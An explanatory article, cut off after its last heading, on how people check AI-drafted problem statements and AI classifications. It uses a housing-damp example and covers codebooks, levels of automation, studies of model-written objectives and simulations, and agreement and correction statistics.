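# Human Review of AI-Written Problem Statements and AI Classifications

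## What is checked and who decides

Human review of AI output means that people check what an AI system has produced, and correct it where needed, before anyone relies on it. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then read documents and write about them. Organisations use them for two jobs that analysts or clerks used to do. One is drafting a problem statement, a short text that sets out what is wrong, for whom, where, when and why, and that later decisions are based on. The other is classification, which means assigning an item, such as a complaint or a case file, to one or more categories of a fixed scheme. A process has a human in the loop if a person reviews the output and can change it before it takes effect.

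An invented example shows how the two jobs are linked. A city housing department receives 1,200 complaints about damp and mould in one winter. It has an AI system read them, write a problem statement for the managers and sort the complaints into categories. According to the draft, tenants in the older blocks have mould in bedrooms and bathrooms from November to March because they ventilate too little. But the tenants say they reported leaks, broken extractor fans and windows that no longer open, and that nobody came to repair them.

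Most of what the department does next depends on the one disputed clause in the draft, which states the cause. If the stated cause is poor ventilation, sensible categories are "windows kept shut", "laundry dried indoors" and "heating too low", and the remedy is a leaflet or an advice visit. If it is missed repairs, the categories become "leak reported, no visit", "fan broken" and "window stuck", and the remedy is a repair crew. A tenant's report that her bathroom window has swollen shut would fall under "windows kept shut" in the ventilation scheme, and she would get a leaflet. In the repairs scheme it would fall under "window stuck", and she would get a carpenter.

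The counts can then mislead the managers further. If they see 700 of the 1,200 complaints under ventilation headings, they may well take this as evidence that ventilation is the cause, even though the scheme had no category for missed repairs.

### The parts of a problem statement

MIT OpenCourseWare, which publishes Massachusetts Institute of Technology course materials free online, teaches a method called Describe-Inquire-State for writing problem statements. The method is for ill-structured problems, which have no clear scope, no single correct answer and no obvious best approach. The writer starts with a rough description of the problem, researches it, and ends with a short statement.

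The research follows five questions listed in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Step 2. Create Your Problem Case*. Who are the stakeholder groups? (A stakeholder is anyone who makes the decision or is affected by it.) What are the effects of the problem on the primary stakeholder group? Where, when and why does the problem occur for that group? The last four questions concern only the primary group, which the author picks, so their answers depend on that choice. If the primary group is tenants, the effects are mould and illness; if it is the housing department, they are repair bills and a backlog of complaints.

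MIT OpenCourseWare's *Your Problem Case*, a worksheet from fall 2025, has student teams choose the primary group by balancing who suffers most against whom the team is best placed to help. It also has them fill in a grid of causes against effects, with a short narrative of how each cause leads to the effects. This exercise is useful, but it would not settle the housing dispute, because closed windows and leaks both lead to mould and either explanation would fit the grid.

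The author then shortens each answer to 20–50 words and combines the five into a statement of 100–150 words that everyone involved can understand. One sample in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Step 3. Create Your Problem Statement* concerns low-income residents of urban villages in China (who). They face ill health, isolation and high costs for cooling and building maintenance (what), mainly inside their homes (where) and in July and August (when), because of the urban heat island effect, dense building, sparse vegetation and other causes (why). A statement should also be solution-neutral, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *SP.248 Preparation Assignment*. The sample's wording meets this requirement because it proposes no remedy, although the causes it lists come close to implying one.

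The MIT OpenCourseWare course separates problem structuring, which is how well the statement follows the method, from problem understanding, which is how correct it is. It advises that a tool like ChatGPT can assess structuring effectively, but that assessing understanding needs an expert. That advice dates from spring 2024, and language models have improved enormously since. A current model might well detect that the complaints are full of repairs and the draft mentions none. But even a stronger model can't determine whether the fans in a given block really are dead without access to the repair log or the block itself.

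Validating a problem statement means checking that it is right for its purpose as well as correctly formed. In MIT OpenCourseWare's 2025 worksheet, the longer problem case is assessed on adherence to the instructions and on correctness, with a valid and relevant citation required for every claim. The final statement is assessed only on adherence, meaning whether it stays within the word limit and covers all five questions. This is reasonable in a classroom, because the instructor can read the case the statement is based on. An AI draft may have no such case behind it, and then a reviewer who checks only length and coverage has not validated it.

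### Categories and the codebook behind them

Classification depends on a codebook, the written definitions and rules for assigning items to categories. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) describes a codebook as a combination of output labels and category entries. A prompt for drafting a codebook with a language model, in *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), shows what a good entry contains: a short label, a definition of one or two sentences, the content it covers, similar content it excludes, and an example. The codebook also has a residual code for relevant material that fits nowhere else. For "fan broken", the housing department might include fans that run but move no air and exclude fans that tenants switch off to save electricity.

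Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish two kinds of error in AI labels. Errors of definition come from an incomplete codebook, and errors of application come from applying the codebook badly. They compared how four real codebooks define "protest". One requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes and violence by protesters. Another has no minimum size and includes violence. A news sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows therefore has different correct labels under different codebooks. Neither definition is more accurate, because they serve different purposes.

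Halterman and Keith worry that language models can let analysts skip defining their categories properly. Human annotators given a vague category ask questions (do strikes count? how many people make a protest?) that force the analyst to write proper definitions. A language model given only the word "protest" can return a plausible label for every document without raising such questions. In their simulations with an incomplete codebook, a more accurate model made the wrong estimate more precise but did not remove the bias. Their argument covers tasks that have one right label once the codebook is complete, not subjective or truly ambiguous ones.

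### Why the two outputs need different checks

A classification is fairly easy to score once the codebook is settled. Experts label a sample of complaints by hand to produce reference labels. They resolve disagreements through adjudication, which means discussing the case or bringing in another judge. The department can then count how often the AI's labels match the reference labels and see which categories the AI confuses. It can also check calibration, which is how closely the AI's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If the AI is well calibrated, 90% of the complaints it labels with 90% confidence should have the right label.

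All of this takes the codebook as given. Under the ventilation scheme, the tenant with the swollen window would still get a leaflet even if an AI system agreed with the experts on 98% of complaints.

No comparable answer key exists for a whole problem statement. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, solutions to ill-structured problems are better or worse rather than correct or incorrect, and their value depends on criteria that a group such as the stakeholders agrees on. Something similar is partly true of the problem statement itself, but some of it is factual. An inspector can visit fifty flats and report how many have leaks, which would help a great deal in establishing the cause. But writing the statement also involves deciding where the problem's boundary lies (for example, whether tenants with mould who never complained count) and how to rank interests such as tenants' health and next year's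 budget. An inspection cannot settle these choices, and the people who will live with them have some claim to a say.

A predictive model can pass a check of its accuracy and still be predicting the wrong thing. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their health needs. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

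Their own experiment tested whether language models choose the right target when they build such predictors. The difficulty they built in was that outcomes in old records depend on what staff decided at the time. If a family received services after a report to a child-welfare agency and no further report came, the child looks low-risk in the records. The agency needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a case with features X, but a model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever staff decided. One remedy is to train only on cases that received no intervention. This works if, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision to intervene was unrelated to the risk without intervention, and if every kind of case had some chance of receiving no intervention.

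Zhang and Coston gave the task to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six models in the initial set dealt with the problem in the child-welfare and healthcare settings. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of responses to an employment task. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, success rose to 99–100%. The models could therefore write the code, but they did not reliably work out which quantity the decision called for. This is one of many kinds of formulation error, and the newer models avoided it nearly every time when given a simple description of how decisions affect outcomes, though somebody had to know to include that description in the prompt.

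In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not adequately account for this effect. A reviewer who read only the explanation could easily have approved the analysis.

### From decision support to full automation

Who makes the final decision is a separate design choice. In decision support, the AI provides a proposal or information, and a person decides. In full automation, the AI output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Most real arrangements fall between the two.

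The standard map of that territory is older than language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, on the ground that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it. They split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each can have its own level of automation. For the housing department, the two ends might look like this:

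| Function | Decision support | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | AI collects complaints and repair records | AI collects complaints and repair records |
| Analysing it | AI drafts the problem statement and proposes categories | AI drafts the problem statement and sets the categories |
| Deciding | A housing officer accepts or changes the cause, the category and the remedy | AI picks the remedy for each complaint |
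| Acting | The officer orders a repair or an advice visit | The system books the visit or sends the leaflet |

The levels come from a ten-point scale that Sheridan published with William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person gets no help from the computer. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. From level 7 up, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

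At level 6, the phrase "human in the loop" can be misleading. If an officer has a day to veto 300 proposed remedies, most will take effect because she never reached them, and those complaints are in effect fully automated. Her control can also be weak at level 4, where she decides every case. If the AI's problem statement treats the ventilation scheme as fixed, she can only choose between a leaflet about windows and a leaflet about heating.

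A department can also automate some items more than others. One way is deferral, in which a stated rule sends certain items from the AI to a person, for example every complaint that mentions a sick child. Whether the person then adds anything depends partly on whether she has already seen the AI's answer, because a first answer can pull her judgement towards it (anchoring) and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). Some laws require human oversight for certain uses, which limits how much a designer may automate.

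The scale also leaves out what kind of help the AI gives. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on decision-making with language models and a human in the loop, and found 17 roles for the model. In some, the model gives an answer or judgment: it predicts an outcome, adopts a persona such as a radiologist, applies set criteria, checks knowledge or judges other output. In others it prepares material, as a data processor that labels text or a formalizer that turns a described problem into variables and constraints. It may also communicate or explain a result, or fit its output to a user's preferences. Several roles are meant to help the person think. In these, the model breaks a decision into steps, prompts reasoning without giving the answer, gives a second opinion, offers alternative perspectives or argues the other side. In groups, it can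 help build consensus or represent a minority view.

A model that sorts the housing complaints is acting as a data processor, or as a criteria applicator if the prompt includes the codebook. The department could also ask the model to argue against its own draft and make the best case for missed repairs. Of the papers in the review, 48 combined at least two roles. Chappidi and colleagues also tried different roles on the same 100 radiology reports and found that the choice of role can change the model's output. Testing the department's system as a labeller therefore doesn't show how well it works as a critic.

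## How AI drafts a problem statement and what experts correct

A language model drafts a problem statement from the material it is given. Suppose a housing department's complaint form has a question about how often the tenant airs the rooms but none about earlier repair requests. Some tenants mention a leak in the free text at the end. A model that reads 1,200 of these forms will find an answer about airing on nearly every one and a leak on perhaps a third, so its draft is likely to blame ventilation. Nobody attached the repair log, which would have corrected the draft.

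The housing officer then writes the prompt. If she types only "summarise the damp problem for managers", the model has to choose the primary group, the period and the cause. She does better to include the five questions (who, what, where, when and why) and ask for a source for each claim. When the model writes its draft, it may fill gaps in the forms from general knowledge about damp housing. Some of these additions will be right, but in the finished text they look no different from what the tenants wrote.

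The officer checks the draft, tells the model what is wrong and gets a new draft. She has to check that one too, because the model can alter other sentences when it fixes one. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) built this loop into a workflow for environmental planning problems. Their checklist, adapted from a protocol for describing simulation models, has five items: the purpose and scope; the people and things involved; the goals, fixed quantities and uncertainties; the processes and their order; and the perspectives of the stakeholders. For each item, researchers compare the draft with their own understanding of the problem and send a correction if the two differ. The procedure is sensible, but an officer who already believes tenants don't open their windows would approve the ventilation draft on all five items.

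The faults in a draft call for different edits, and the reviewer needs different knowledge to make them:

| Fault | Example in the housing draft | Edit | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No mention of the leaks that tenants reported | Add the fact | The repair log, or a tenant |
| Duplicate | "Mould on bedroom walls" and "fungal growth in sleeping areas" as two effects | Merge the two | Mostly the draft itself |
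| Means listed as an end | "Too few advice visits" as one of the harms | Remove it, or move it to a list of possible remedies | What the decision-maker wants in the end |
| Invented assumption | "Most tenants dry laundry indoors", which no form supports | Delete it or find evidence | The source of each claim |
| Wrong boundary | Only flats whose tenants complained | Redraw the scope and redo the counts | A decision about whose problem it is |

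Merging two descriptions of mould takes a minute, but redrawing the problem's boundary can change all the other sentences in the statement. Tenants who read the draft may want further changes to how it presents their case.

### Twenty objectives and still incomplete

Several of these faults appeared in a detailed test of lists of objectives, which are closely related to problem statements and set out what a decision should achieve. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert (2025) took six decision problems for which analysts had already published carefully argued lists, and used those lists as the benchmark. The problems were evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, supplying the US Department of Defense with energy, planning cybersecurity, developing automated driving systems and choosing which early-stage drugs to pursue.

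For each problem, Simon and Siebert gave two prompts to GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model. The simple prompt was what a layperson might type, with one sentence asking for objectives in that setting and a request to start each with "maximize" or "minimize". For the detailed prompt, they added definitions of nine properties of a good list, which come from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. They also told the model to leave out means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. They avoided the exact wording of the published papers to make the model less likely to draw its answer from them.

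The two researchers then scored all twelve lists on every property, from 1 (strongly disagree that the list has it) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Property | A list has it if | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | all stakeholders can follow it, with little jargon | 6.25 |
| Controllable | the choice can affect performance on every objective | 5 |
| Measurable | every objective has a clear measure | 5 |
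| Operational | analysts can get the information to assess each option | 5 |
| Essential | it contains only what must count in the choice | 3 |
| Nonredundant | nothing counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | it covers everything that might reasonably affect the choice | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | analysts can assess each objective separately and then combine the results | 2.75 |
| Concise | it groups very similar objectives together | 2 |

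A reader can check the four high-scoring properties one objective at a time, but most of the low-scoring ones are properties of the whole list. A reviewer who goes line by line, asking whether each objective is reasonable, would therefore approve most of them and miss the main faults.

Long lists still missed objectives. Eleven of the twelve lists had exactly 20 objectives and the other had 15. The evacuation lists left out risks to responders, the effect on friends and relatives, and the operations of the property. The lists for automated driving left out speed and comfort, and those for drug development left out the economic cost to society. Keeney read the two evacuation lists and called them "better than most individuals could create", but he would not use either for a serious analysis.

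The defence-energy lists were an exception, scoring 6 and 5.5 for completeness. Simon and Siebert suggest this is because the published objectives in that case came from public documents, which the model had probably seen in training. If they are right, the completeness of the model's lists in other cases will depend on whether someone has already written the objectives down.

The detailed prompt helped surprisingly little. It raised 15 of 54 scores, 10 of them by only half a point, and lowered 6. The model mostly did not follow the instruction to leave out means objectives.

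Simon and Siebert rated the lists themselves, discussing the lists and the criteria before settling on joint scores. Their separate ratings were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.927), and at least one outside author of each original paper reviewed the results. One of these reviewers said that the objectives missing from the AI's lists were relatively unimportant, and Simon and Siebert raised the completeness scores. Each of them had also co-written one of the six benchmark papers, which might have made them judge the AI's lists more harshly, but the AI's lists scored highest for completeness on the problems from those two papers.

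The choice of model is a bigger limitation. Every list scored in the paper came from GPT-4o Mini, although the comparison covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher. The researchers ran some of the prompts on the other tools as a check and found broadly the same faults, except that Gemini consistently wrote shorter lists. All of these models are now old, so the medians are a poor guide to how many faults a current one would make.

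### Means and ends

A fundamental objective is something the decision-maker cares about for its own sake in the decision at hand. In the automated driving case, GPT-4o Mini proposed minimising response time, which is a means objective. A car that reacts sooner is better because it has fewer crashes, and the analyst already counts crashes under safety.

Counting both safety and response time can reverse a decision. Suppose a city compares two automated buses by adding up scores out of ten. Bus A gets 8 for safety and 4 for comfort, which makes 12. Bus B gets 5 and 8, which makes 13, so B wins. If the city then adds response time, and A gets 9 while B gets 5, A wins by 21 to 18, although nobody has learned anything new about how safe or comfortable either bus is.

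Objectives can also interact even when neither is a means to the other. The value of making an attack on an energy supply less likely depends on how much damage the attack would do. The published analysis of defence energy therefore combines likelihood and damage into a single objective, vulnerability.

Simon and Siebert tried two more ways to get the model to avoid such faults on the cybersecurity and drug development problems. For the first, step-by-step guidance, they added nine devices that Keeney suggests for helping people articulate objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal option. The second was a critique from an expert, who told the model what was wrong (for example, that two objectives interact) but not how to restate the objectives. In each cell below, the first score is for cybersecurity and the second for drug development.

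| Property | Detailed prompt | With guidance | With critique | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonredundant | 2 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| Decomposable | 1.5 / 3 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 2 / 3 | 4.5 / 4.5 |
| Concise | 2 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3.5 / 3 | 4.5 / 5 |
| Complete | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 4.5 | 4 / 4.5 |

With both techniques, the lists shrank to six objectives each and lost most of their overlap. Completeness barely changed, rising one point in one case and falling half a point in the other. Two problems are a small sample, but the result makes sense because the expert could point out overlapping objectives, while the experiment's rules kept her from directly supplying missing ones.

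For practical use, Simon and Siebert recommend dividing the work in four steps:

1. People write their own list first, so that the AI's list does not anchor them. Then the AI writes one, from a detailed prompt.
2. People merge the lists by hand. If an objective appears on only one, they ask whether it is essential and whether it repeats another.
3. The AI improves the wording and measurability of individual objectives. People then remove overlaps and group what belongs together.
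4. The decision-makers check whether the list as a whole fits the decision. A serious doubt can send everyone back to the beginning.

The analysts demonstrated the method on defence energy, using a human list they made up for the purpose. The human list had nine objectives and the AI's had twelve, and merging the two left nine. In the third step, the AI rewrote "minimize energy consumption" as minimising energy use without reducing mission capability. Because this combined two objectives, the analysts shortened it to "maximize mission capability". They then deleted operational readiness because it matters through its influence on mission capability. The final list had six objectives.

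People also make debatable cuts when they merge their list with the AI's. The analysts dropped domestic energy jobs and political friction, which were on the human list but not the AI's. That may be right for a defence department, but a senator from a coal state would probably want the jobs included.

One of the final six objectives was to minimise the vulnerability of supply and logistics. Simon and Siebert note that many decision-makers would treat this as an end in itself, but that for the defence organisation as a whole it is a means to mission capability and the safety of personnel. So a reviewer can't tell from the wording alone whether an objective is a means or an end; she has to know who is deciding. In the housing department, clearing the repair backlog could be an end for the repairs manager, but for the tenant it is only a way to get a dry bedroom.

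### A lake, a wind farm and a known answer

Pei and colleagues tested a more recent model, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant (December 2025), on the more formal task of turning a plain-language description of a problem into a simulation that planners can run. Their workflow has four steps. The model first lists the parts of the problem, such as what the decision-makers control, what they want, how the system changes over time and which quantities are uncertain. It then describes the problem from each stakeholder group's perspective. Next, it combines these descriptions into one specification, in which each group takes the others' decisions as given. Finally, it writes the program in Python. Researchers apply the five-item checklist after each of the first three steps and test the program after the fourth.

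Their first case is a standard textbook problem. A town earns money from industry and farming that pollute a lake. The lake cleans itself up to a point, but beyond a certain level of pollution it turns permanently murky and choked with algae. The pollution X changes from one year to the next as follows:

X(t+1) = X(t) + a(t) + X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q) − b·X(t) + ε(t)

Here a(t) is the pollution the town adds and ε(t) is natural inflow. The term with q is the pollution the lake recycles, and b is the rate at which the lake removes pollution. The danger threshold is the pollution level X at which recycling equals removal, X^q / (1 + X^q) = b·X.

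The description contained all of this, but the model handled the threshold correctly on its first attempt in only one of four runs. In the run that Pei and colleagues describe in detail, it listed the threshold as a constant, an error that one correction prompt fixed. The threshold depends on b and q, and nobody knows the probabilities of their possible values. With q at 2 and b at 0.42, the values in their simulations, the equation puts the threshold at about 0.54. If the lake removes pollution more slowly, with b at 0.3, the threshold falls to about 0.33. A town that had fixed 0.54 in its plan could then ruin the lake while believing that pollution was still well below the threshold.

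This small edit has large consequences, and the reviewer could make it from the text she already had. The second case shows what happens when she can't. An energy company wants to know what a wind-power producer would earn in a market where producers bid a day ahead. The researchers gave the model a full description or a brief one such as a busy stakeholder might give. Before any correction, the model identified an average of 28 of 29 components over four runs from the full description, compared with 8 from the brief one.

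Getting from 8 to 29 took an average of 4.5 rounds of correction, against 0.8 with the full description. In the run Pei and colleagues describe, people had to specify how market demand is calculated, how the different producers decide on their bids and what happens if the wind producer delivers less than it promised. A shortfall could easily make the investment fail. If the producer promises 300 megawatt-hours for one hour at $50 each and the wind yields only 200, the model would put its revenue at $15,000 without a penalty, but at $7,000 with a penalty of $80 for each missing megawatt-hour.

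Even after these additions, the specification failed the checklist once more. The model had allowed for long-term shifts in some quantities that the researchers' own description holds constant, so the researchers had the model remove the shifts. Such shifts might well belong in an analysis of a real wind power investment. The researchers counted them as a fault because the correct specification they were comparing against did not include them.

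Pei and colleagues wrote the full specification for both hypothetical cases in advance and corrected each draft until it matched. In the experiments, they also named the stakeholder perspectives themselves (for the lake, a local community and an environmental regulator), although the workflow is meant to help find perspectives that people have overlooked. The study therefore shows that someone who knows the right answer can steer the model to it in a few rounds, but not that a reviewer without the answer would notice a wrong framing. For example, a company that had never heard of the shortfall penalty would have had no reason to ask for it.

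Testing the programs caught errors that a reader might have missed. In one lake run, the program searched the wrong range for the threshold and got the wrong value. The lake programs needed an average of 2.5 rounds of correction. A written problem statement can't be tested by running it, so someone has to inspect the flats to check it.

### Rules that no expert gave

A draft may also contain a decision rule that the model made up. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025) worked through an example in a single dialogue with Perplexity AI, a search service that then ran on models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. The question was whether a team should spend two months answering a funder's call for proposals.

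The model first wrote twenty yes/no questions, such as whether the team could meet the deadline and whether it had the necessary expertise. Twenty such questions have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of answers, so the researchers asked for a hierarchy that would make the task manageable. The model instead replaced the twenty questions with eleven more general ones, so the originals would never have been answered. For example, it merged expertise, deadline, capacity and resources into a single question about internal capacity. When the researchers insisted on keeping the original questions, the model restored them under seven broader questions, but a "no" to a broad question could now end the evaluation. The researchers objected that one "no" need not end it, and the model switched to votes, with thresholds of two out of three or three out of four at earlier steps and six out of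 seven at the end.

No expert had given any of these thresholds, and some are plainly bad. One group of four questions covers eligibility, legal qualification to receive the money, expertise and experience. A team needs only three "yes" answers to pass, so it could be rated ready even if it is legally barred from receiving the grant.

A made-up rule can sound reasonable and still miss most of the cases it should cover. Kovalerchuk and Fegley calculated an example with five yes/no attributes: a new idea, a familiar topic, collaborators, a qualified team and past success. Suppose the team would bid whenever it has a new idea and at least one of the other four, which covers 15 of the 32 possible combinations. If the model guesses that the team needs a new idea, a qualified team and at least two of the remaining three, it would recommend a bid in only 4 of those 15 cases.

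With twenty attributes and rules of the same type, the guessed rule and the true one disagree on 0.76% of all combinations, but those disagreements make up 97.3% of the cases where the team would want to bid. A reviewer who looked only at overall agreement would think the guessed rule was nearly perfect. The researchers constructed these rules, so the figures show how bad a mismatch could be but are weak evidence of how bad a typical one is.

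If the rule is deleted, the team will need another. Kovalerchuk and Fegley propose getting it from the expert by asking her about selected combinations of conditions and inferring the rest. If she would bid with only a new idea and a qualified team, she would also bid with those two and a collaborator, so the team doesn't need to ask about that combination. In one of their examples, four answers settled 64.8% of 128 combinations. The method works only if the questions are worded so that a "yes" never counts against bidding.

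The paper also includes a human expert's set of questions. The first ones are about the team's history with the technical monitor, the funder's official who oversees the project: do we know this person, have we been in touch in the last year, would we work with them again? None of the model's twenty questions covered this history. A current model might well ask about the relationship, but it couldn't supply the answer. For example, a search of documents wouldn't reveal that the last project with this official ended in a quarrel if nobody wrote it down.

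### What better prompts and models can fix

Duplicates are the easiest fault to remove, because both versions are in the draft. GPT-4o Mini removed most of its overlaps when given detailed guidance and an expert's critique, and a current model could probably write much of that critique. The same approach should also correct many means listed as ends. Cases like supply vulnerability will remain difficult until the prompt specifies who is making the decision.

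An AI draft can omit points the model could have inferred and facts it had no way to know. A better model may well include the first kind, such as the risk to rescuers who enter a burning building. The second kind includes facts such as the leak that the tenant in flat 14 reported in October. The department can supply some of these facts by attaching the repair log, but others were never in any file. For example, a caretaker may know that the contractor signs off visits he didn't make, so the log shows repairs that never happened.

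Prompting the model to list its questions before it drafts anything can help. In the brief wind-power case, a natural question would have been "What happens if the wind producer delivers less than it promised?" Asking it might have avoided one round of correction, though someone who knows the market would still have had to answer it.

Invented assumptions are easier to catch if the prompt requires a source for every claim, because the reviewer can then check the sources and strike out any claim without one. Having the model reason for longer may not reduce these assumptions. Pei and colleagues chose the Instant version of ChatGPT 5.2 partly because the Thinking version, which reasons longer before answering, consistently added components that were not in the description. Some additions are useful, such as an objective the stakeholder forgot to mention, so the reviewer has to judge each one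 instead of rejecting them all.

A wrong boundary is the hardest fault to correct with a better model. A model can propose other boundaries, and *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates* (Sabbah and Li, 2025) recommends using models to generate alternative framings. A model might point out that the draft covers only flats whose tenants complained, and estimate how many more flats in the same blocks are likely to have mould. The managers and tenants must still decide whether to include those flats.

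## Checking AI classifications against expert labels

Suppose the housing department has 10,800 complaints from the past two years on every subject, from noise and lifts to heating and damp. It wants to know how many are about damp, and an AI system has labelled them all. Checking those labels against experts' takes five steps:

1. The officers write the codebook entry for "damp", including borderline cases such as condensation that dries by noon.
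2. They draw 400 complaints at random. Two surveyors label each one separately, without seeing the AI's labels, and settle their differences by adjudication.
3. The officers compare the surveyors' labels with the AI's.
4. They read every complaint where the two differ, and revise the codebook or the prompt.
5. They repeat the test on 400 fresh complaints.

The surveyors label the complaints without seeing the AI's classifications, so that anchoring doesn't inflate the score. The last step needs new complaints because officers can reword a prompt until the AI classifies the old 400 correctly without making it any better at classifying the rest.

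Step 4 takes the most judgement. The AI may have misapplied a clear rule, a surveyor may have slipped, or the codebook may not cover the case. Suppose 15 of the AI's apparent errors are complaints about a burst pipe that soaked a carpet. If the codebook doesn't mention one-off floods, the remedy is a new sentence in the codebook, and the surveyors have to relabel their own complaints under the new rule too. (Some disagreements between experts survive any rule, and those need a different treatment.)

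### Five scores from the same 400 complaints

Suppose the test on fresh complaints gives these counts:

| | Experts: damp | Experts: not damp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: damp | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| AI: not damp | 12 | 268 | 280 |
| Total | 96 | 304 | 400 |

The 36 complaints are false alarms and the 12 are misses. Precision is the share of the AI's damp labels that are right, which is 84 out of 120, or 0.70. Misses don't affect it, so an AI that correctly labeled one damp complaint and missed the other 95 would have a precision of 1.

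Recall is the share of real damp complaints that the AI finds, which is 84 out of 96, or 0.875. False alarms don't affect recall, so an AI that marked all 400 complaints as damp would score 1. This estimate is based on only 96 complaints, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. For a category that covers 2% of complaints, a sample of 400 would contain about eight cases, far too few to measure recall.

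Accuracy is the share of all labels that match, here (84 + 268) / 400 = 0.88. This is less reassuring than it seems, because labeling every complaint "not damp" would give an accuracy of 0.76.

Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The AI marks 30% of complaints as damp and the experts mark 24%. If both labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on "damp" 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.072 of the time and on "not damp" 0.70 × 0.76 = 0.532 of the time, which makes 0.604 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

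κ = (0.88 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.604) = 0.276 / 0.396 ≈ 0.70

Kappa weights false alarms and misses equally, although a false alarm wastes a visit by the department and a miss may leave a child sleeping in a mouldy room. Kappa also depends on how common the category is. Suppose that in summer only 5% of complaints are about damp, and that the AI classifies complaints as well as before, finding 87.5% of the damp ones and wrongly marking 11.8% of the others as damp. Its accuracy stays at 0.88, but kappa drops to 0.38 and precision to 0.28. An officer comparing the two seasons might wrongly conclude that the AI had got worse.

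Many evaluations report a single figure, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here it is 2 × 84 / (120 + 96) = 0.78. F1 leaves out the 268 complaints that both the AI and the experts classified as irrelevant. Two systems can also have the same F1 when one mostly misses relevant complaints and the other mostly flags irrelevant ones.

### Correcting a total

Surveyors have now read 800 complaints, and only the AI has labelled the other 10,000. It marks 3,000 of those, or 30%, as damp. If the managers treated these labels as correct, the usual formula would give a 95% interval of only 0.9 points either side of 30%, even though the sample suggests that 30% is 6 points too high.

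The officers can use the sample to correct the AI's 30% figure. For each of the 400 complaints, they score the AI's label and the experts' label as 1 for "damp" or 0 for "not damp", then subtract the AI's score from the experts'. The result is −1 for the 36 false alarms, +1 for the 12 misses and 0 for the other 352. The mean difference is −24 / 400, or −6 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 30% to 24%, or about 2,400 complaints.

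In general, if f(x) is the AI's label for item x and y is the expert's, the corrected estimate is

θ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)]

The first sum runs over the N items that have only an AI label, and the second over the n items that experts also labelled. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Both sums contribute to the estimate's uncertainty. The differences have a variance of 0.1164 and the AI's labels have a variance of 0.21, so the variance of the estimate is 0.1164 / 400 + 0.21 / 10,000 = 0.000312. Multiplying its square root by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. Using the 400 expert labels alone, the department would also estimate 24%, but with a variance of 0.24 × 0.76 / 400 = 0.000456 and a wider interval of 4.2 points either side.

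Without the AI's 10,000 labels, the surveyors would have to read about 185 more complaints to reach an interval of 3.5 points. The benefit is modest because this AI is wrong on 48 of 400 complaints. If it made only 12 errors, six of each kind, the interval would shrink to about 1.9 points. A statistician can also give noisy AI labels less than full weight in both sums. In this example the best weight is about 0.63, which narrows the interval to 3.0 points.

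The correction works only if the experts label a random sample of items. Suppose the surveyors had checked only complaints that the AI marked as damp. They would have found that 30% of those marks were wrong and cut the estimated share of damp complaints from 30% to 21%. But they would not have seen the damp complaints that the AI failed to mark, which are 3% of all complaints. The sample also has to come from the same pool as the items it corrects, so errors measured on winter complaints can't be used to correct a summer total.

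The chance of selection need not be equal for every item, as long as the officers know it. Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning, also from 2023, replaces each AI label with

f(x) + (R/π) [y − f(x)]

where R is 1 if an expert labelled the item and 0 if not, and π is the item's chance of selection. If the department samples one in ten complaints from families with small children and one in fifty of the rest, each difference it finds counts ten times in the first group and fifty times in the second. Analysts can then use the corrected values in a regression as well as in a simple total.

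None of this changes any individual label. The 10,000 complaints still include about 900 false alarms and 300 misses, and the officers don't know which ones they are. The managers can budget for 2,400 damp cases, but a repair crew working from the AI's list would visit about 900 flats without damp and miss about 300 that have it. Finding those flats requires a different method, one that selects individual complaints for a person to read.

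### How labelling errors turn into false findings

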